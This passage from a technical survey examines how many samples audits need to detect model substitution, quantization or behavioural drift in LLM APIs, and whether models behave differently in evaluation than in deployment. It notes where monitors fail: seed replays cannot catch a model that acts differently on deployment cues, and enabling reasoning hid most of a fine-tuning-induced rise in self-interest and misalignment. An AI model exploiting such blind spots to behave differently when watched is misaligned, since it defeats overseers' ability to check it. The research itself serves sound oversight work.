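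In the summer of 2024 they applied the character version to 31 commercial endpoints (a company's service for one particular model) at nine companies and flagged 11, including every endpoint they tested from Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. A pass meant little for some models, however. Under the same rules, which were stricter than in the simulations, the test never flagged an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B and flagged a watermarked copy only 12% of the time.

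### Why a later audit found so little power

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the same test with 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token completions. On smaller models, the test's power to detect an 8-bit copy stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, no better than rejecting at random. They also argue that differences in the software that runs a model and returns its replies can make the test reject the correct model.

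Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in effect size. The median of 77.4% covers several alterations, including watermarks and 4-bit copies, whereas Cai, Shi and colleagues tested only 8-bit copies. The table above also contains power values as low as theirs, such as 0.08 for Llama-3.1 8B. By a normal approximation, reaching 80% power for that model would take between 1,700 and 7,000 completions per side. The range is wide because the size of a difference is hard to estimate when power is so close to the false-alarm rate.

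Cai, Shi and colleagues also simulated a company that sends only some requests to the 8-bit copy, using 70-billion-parameter Llama models, on which the test had worked well. When 20% of the completions came from the copy, power fell to about 0.05. The mixture rule predicts such a fall, because a 20% share cuts the MMD to a fifth and so multiplies the number of completions needed by 25. If 250 per side are enough to detect full substitution, about 6,250 should be enough here. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, a 2026 analysis of services that mix models in this way, finds that the number of calls needed grows like 1/ε if the models' answers differ widely and like 1/ε² if they differ only slightly, much as it did for rare behaviours.

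The choice of statistic also matters. Cai, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantized copies of a model from the original, using 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy on new replies was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. One likely reason is that these classifiers had to find a difference that holds across many topics, while the Hamming test compares only completions of the same prompt. The classifier experiments also used different prompts and a lower temperature, so they don't isolate the effect of the statistic.

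Benchmark scores were even less sensitive. Llama-3 70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and an 8-bit copy in a different format scored 77.84%. By the refusal formula, detecting that gap would take about 250,000 independent answers from each model.

The remaining disagreement is about the null hypothesis. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects a model's calculations. That order depends on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. When Cai, Shi and colleagues sent 100 questions to several companies and had each model pick its most likely token at every step, no reply exactly matched the one from their own computer. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, which can then change the rest of the reply, so these mismatches don't show that the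 output distributions differ much.

Different software can make P and Q differ even when the weights are identical. Whether a rejection is then a false alarm depends on what the auditor meant to test. Gao and colleagues partly allowed for this by flagging an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions, and only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected.

Cai, Shi and colleagues cite Together AI as a reputable company whose outputs can be far from the reference, but all of its endpoints had passed the 2024 audit. (Percy Liang, who co-wrote the audit, co-founded the company, which the audit paper discloses.) Both descriptions may be fair, because on programming tasks a test at the 1% level rejected Together AI's Llama-3.1 8B in 27% of repeats, well above 1% but below the limit of 50%. Comparing the unaltered model with itself gave a rejection rate of 10%,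 so part of the excess over 1% came from the test.

An auditor comparing evaluation outputs with deployment outputs has the same problem if the two come from different servers. The auditor can run the unchanged model on every acceptable set-up and base the threshold on the differences among those runs. This raises the threshold, so detecting a given change takes more outputs.

### Tests that use more than the text

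A completion is one random draw from a model's distribution, and many of the samples in the earlier sections are needed to average out that randomness. An auditor who can see or control more than the text can use fewer samples.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a local copy of the model to reduce the number of replies needed from the company. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe it in *DiFR*, the auditor collects one reply per prompt from the company and typically 100 from the local copy. The auditor then scores each reply by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, and finds the position of the company's reply among the local replies. If both sides serve the same model, every position is equally likely, so the positions should be spread evenly over many prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs* reports that this detects substitutions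 more reliably than existing methods. The test works only if the auditor has the model's weights, and its developers haven't tried it against a company that knows the method.

Some companies return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Suppose the first token of a reply decides whether it is a refusal. If the auditor can only count refusals, distinguishing a 10% chance of refusal from a 15% chance takes 683 replies per side. If the company also reports that token's log probability, a few requests would be enough, because the only noise left comes from rounding.

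In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request one token at a time and compare average log probabilities. They report that this detects a single step of fine-tuning and is 1,000 times cheaper than earlier methods. But many companies don't return log probabilities. In March 2025, Cai, Shi and colleagues found that Anthropic, Mistral, AWS Bedrock and Nebius AI didn't.

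Choosing the right prompts can reduce the number of replies needed, even when the auditor sees only text. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely next token. Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.05. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and detecting the change takes about 25,000 one-token replies per side. At temperature 0.1, it rises to 62.2%, and detection takes about 250. The paper reports costs 30 times lower than those of existing methods and performance close to that of the best methods that use log probabilities.

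Questions with few possible answers also require fewer samples, because the number needed grows with the number of categories. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models from the distribution of one-token answers. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the indicator kernel to an agent's choice of tool, where exact matches are common. The 2024 design is still used for longer text, and *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reproduces it as a baseline with 25 prompts and ten completions per prompt.

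Controlling the randomness reduces the number of samples needed the most. Many programs pick a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. A verifier with the same model and random seed can generate the same noise and predict the token. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched the prediction. When a token doesn't match, the verifier records how much higher the total was for its own token than for the company's. Rounding produces only small gaps, while a quantized model produces larger ones. The test averages these gaps after capping extreme values.

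With 300 output tokens, this method separated 4-bit copies from unaltered models with an AUC (also called AUROC) above 0.999, which implies at least 98% power at the 5% level. The Hamming test uses up to 12,500 tokens per side to reach 0.93 on Llama-3 8B. If the company also sends compressed copies of the model's internal activations, two tokens are enough.

Hardware affects these methods too. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of graphics processor as legitimate, the unaltered runs of one Qwen model varied so much that a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 became hard to detect.

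### A drift test that measures its own noise

Kaplan asks how small a change in a model's behaviour a test can detect. His main tests use sets of 30 paraphrased questions, and another model labels the answers. One test measures "self-interest" by how often a model declines resources or access beyond what its task needs.

He first compared each model with itself by having every version answer all the questions twice, so the true difference was zero. Over 40 such comparisons, the two self-interest rates typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance. The labelling model caused only 2% to 16% of the noise in later comparisons. Most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better labelling model.

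Kaplan then created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and choosing what share of the answers were subtly harmful. He compared each resulting model with the same original model fine-tuned only on correct answers, since any fine-tuning can change behaviour.

The smallest change that the self-interest test could detect with 80% power was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because about 95% of them were aligned. It was 6.5 to 8 points for Qwen with reasoning off and 8 to 11 points for Llama. Detecting a 5-point change in these noisier cases would take 50 to 140 questions, each with six paraphrases. For a separate set of 35 harmful requests without paraphrases, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

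Detecting a difference in a rare behaviour takes far more replies. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies per model, and the refusal formula gives the same number. He points out that some published rates in this range were measured with only eight questions.

The most important result for sample size came from switching off Qwen's reasoning. The table shows the change in its rate of aligned self-interest answers, in percentage points:

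| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

Each row describes the same weights. At a harmful share of 75%, 30 questions were enough to show the change clearly when reasoning was off. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, which was within the noise. A few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the change. If the true difference is 1.2 points, detecting it would take about 210 questions, and the result would still be doubtful because the unmodified model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers. Adding samples is a poor substitute for also testing with reasoning off, a setting a company may use in deployment to save time.

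Combining different behaviours into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour, the rate of aligned answers fell by about 18 points for self-interest but by only 2.6 points overall, with an interval for the overall change that included zero.

### How far these numbers apply to evaluation and deployment

Most of these studies compare two models, or two versions of a model, on the same prompts, rather than comparing one model's outputs in tests with its outputs in real use. So do Richter and colleagues' sequential audit and *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026). In the second of these, a language model reads 20 pairs of replies from the original and modified versions and proposes a description of how they differ. Another model then tries to use the description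 to tell the two versions apart on prompts that the first didn't see. Garg and colleagues did hold the model fixed in their Indic-language study, but they changed only a cue in the prompt. Kaplan had no real user questions to compare with his own questions, which two judging models rated 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test.

The figure of 250 completions doesn't carry over directly to user traffic, because the kernel behind it compares only replies to the same prompt, and user prompts seldom repeat. If the kernel also compared replies to different prompts, differences in topic would add noise, and a change in the prompts alone could make the test report a difference. The rank-based test suits logs better because it needs only one logged reply per prompt. A developer could run each logged request through the evaluation set-up 100 times and see where the logged reply ranks among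 those 100 replies.

Seed-based checks can't show whether a model acts the same way in tests as it does in real use. They replay the full input, including any system prompt or other sign of real use, so if the model behaves differently because of that sign, the replay reproduces the behaviour and the check passes. A pass confirms that the company ran the right model with the right settings.

Kaur compared two sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Each set differed measurably from the real queries, by 0.014 to 0.020 on the paper's distance measure, about as much as the sets differed from each other (0.014 to 0.022). These distances measure how much the inputs differ, not how differently a model would respond to them. Kaur adds that little can be learned from ordinary traffic about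 the attacks that such benchmarks imitate, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* comes closer to comparing evaluation outputs with deployment outputs. It compares misbehaviour rates predicted from simulated conversations with the rates in production, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. If the conversations were independent and split equally, each deployment would supply 325,000, enough to detect a rise in refusals from 10% to about 10.2% between any two deployments. The data come from users who allow their conversations to be used to improve the models, and exclude business accounts, temporary chats and traffic from other companies' software, so no sample of these data, however large, would reveal a difference confined to those uses.

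Developers could also make this comparison routinely. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) proposes saving the distribution of a model's responses before release, then measuring how far the production responses are from it as logs accumulate, grouping similar interactions when data are scarce. Chance alone inflates such distances in small samples, so a developer would also need something like Kaplan's comparison of a model with itself at the same sample size.
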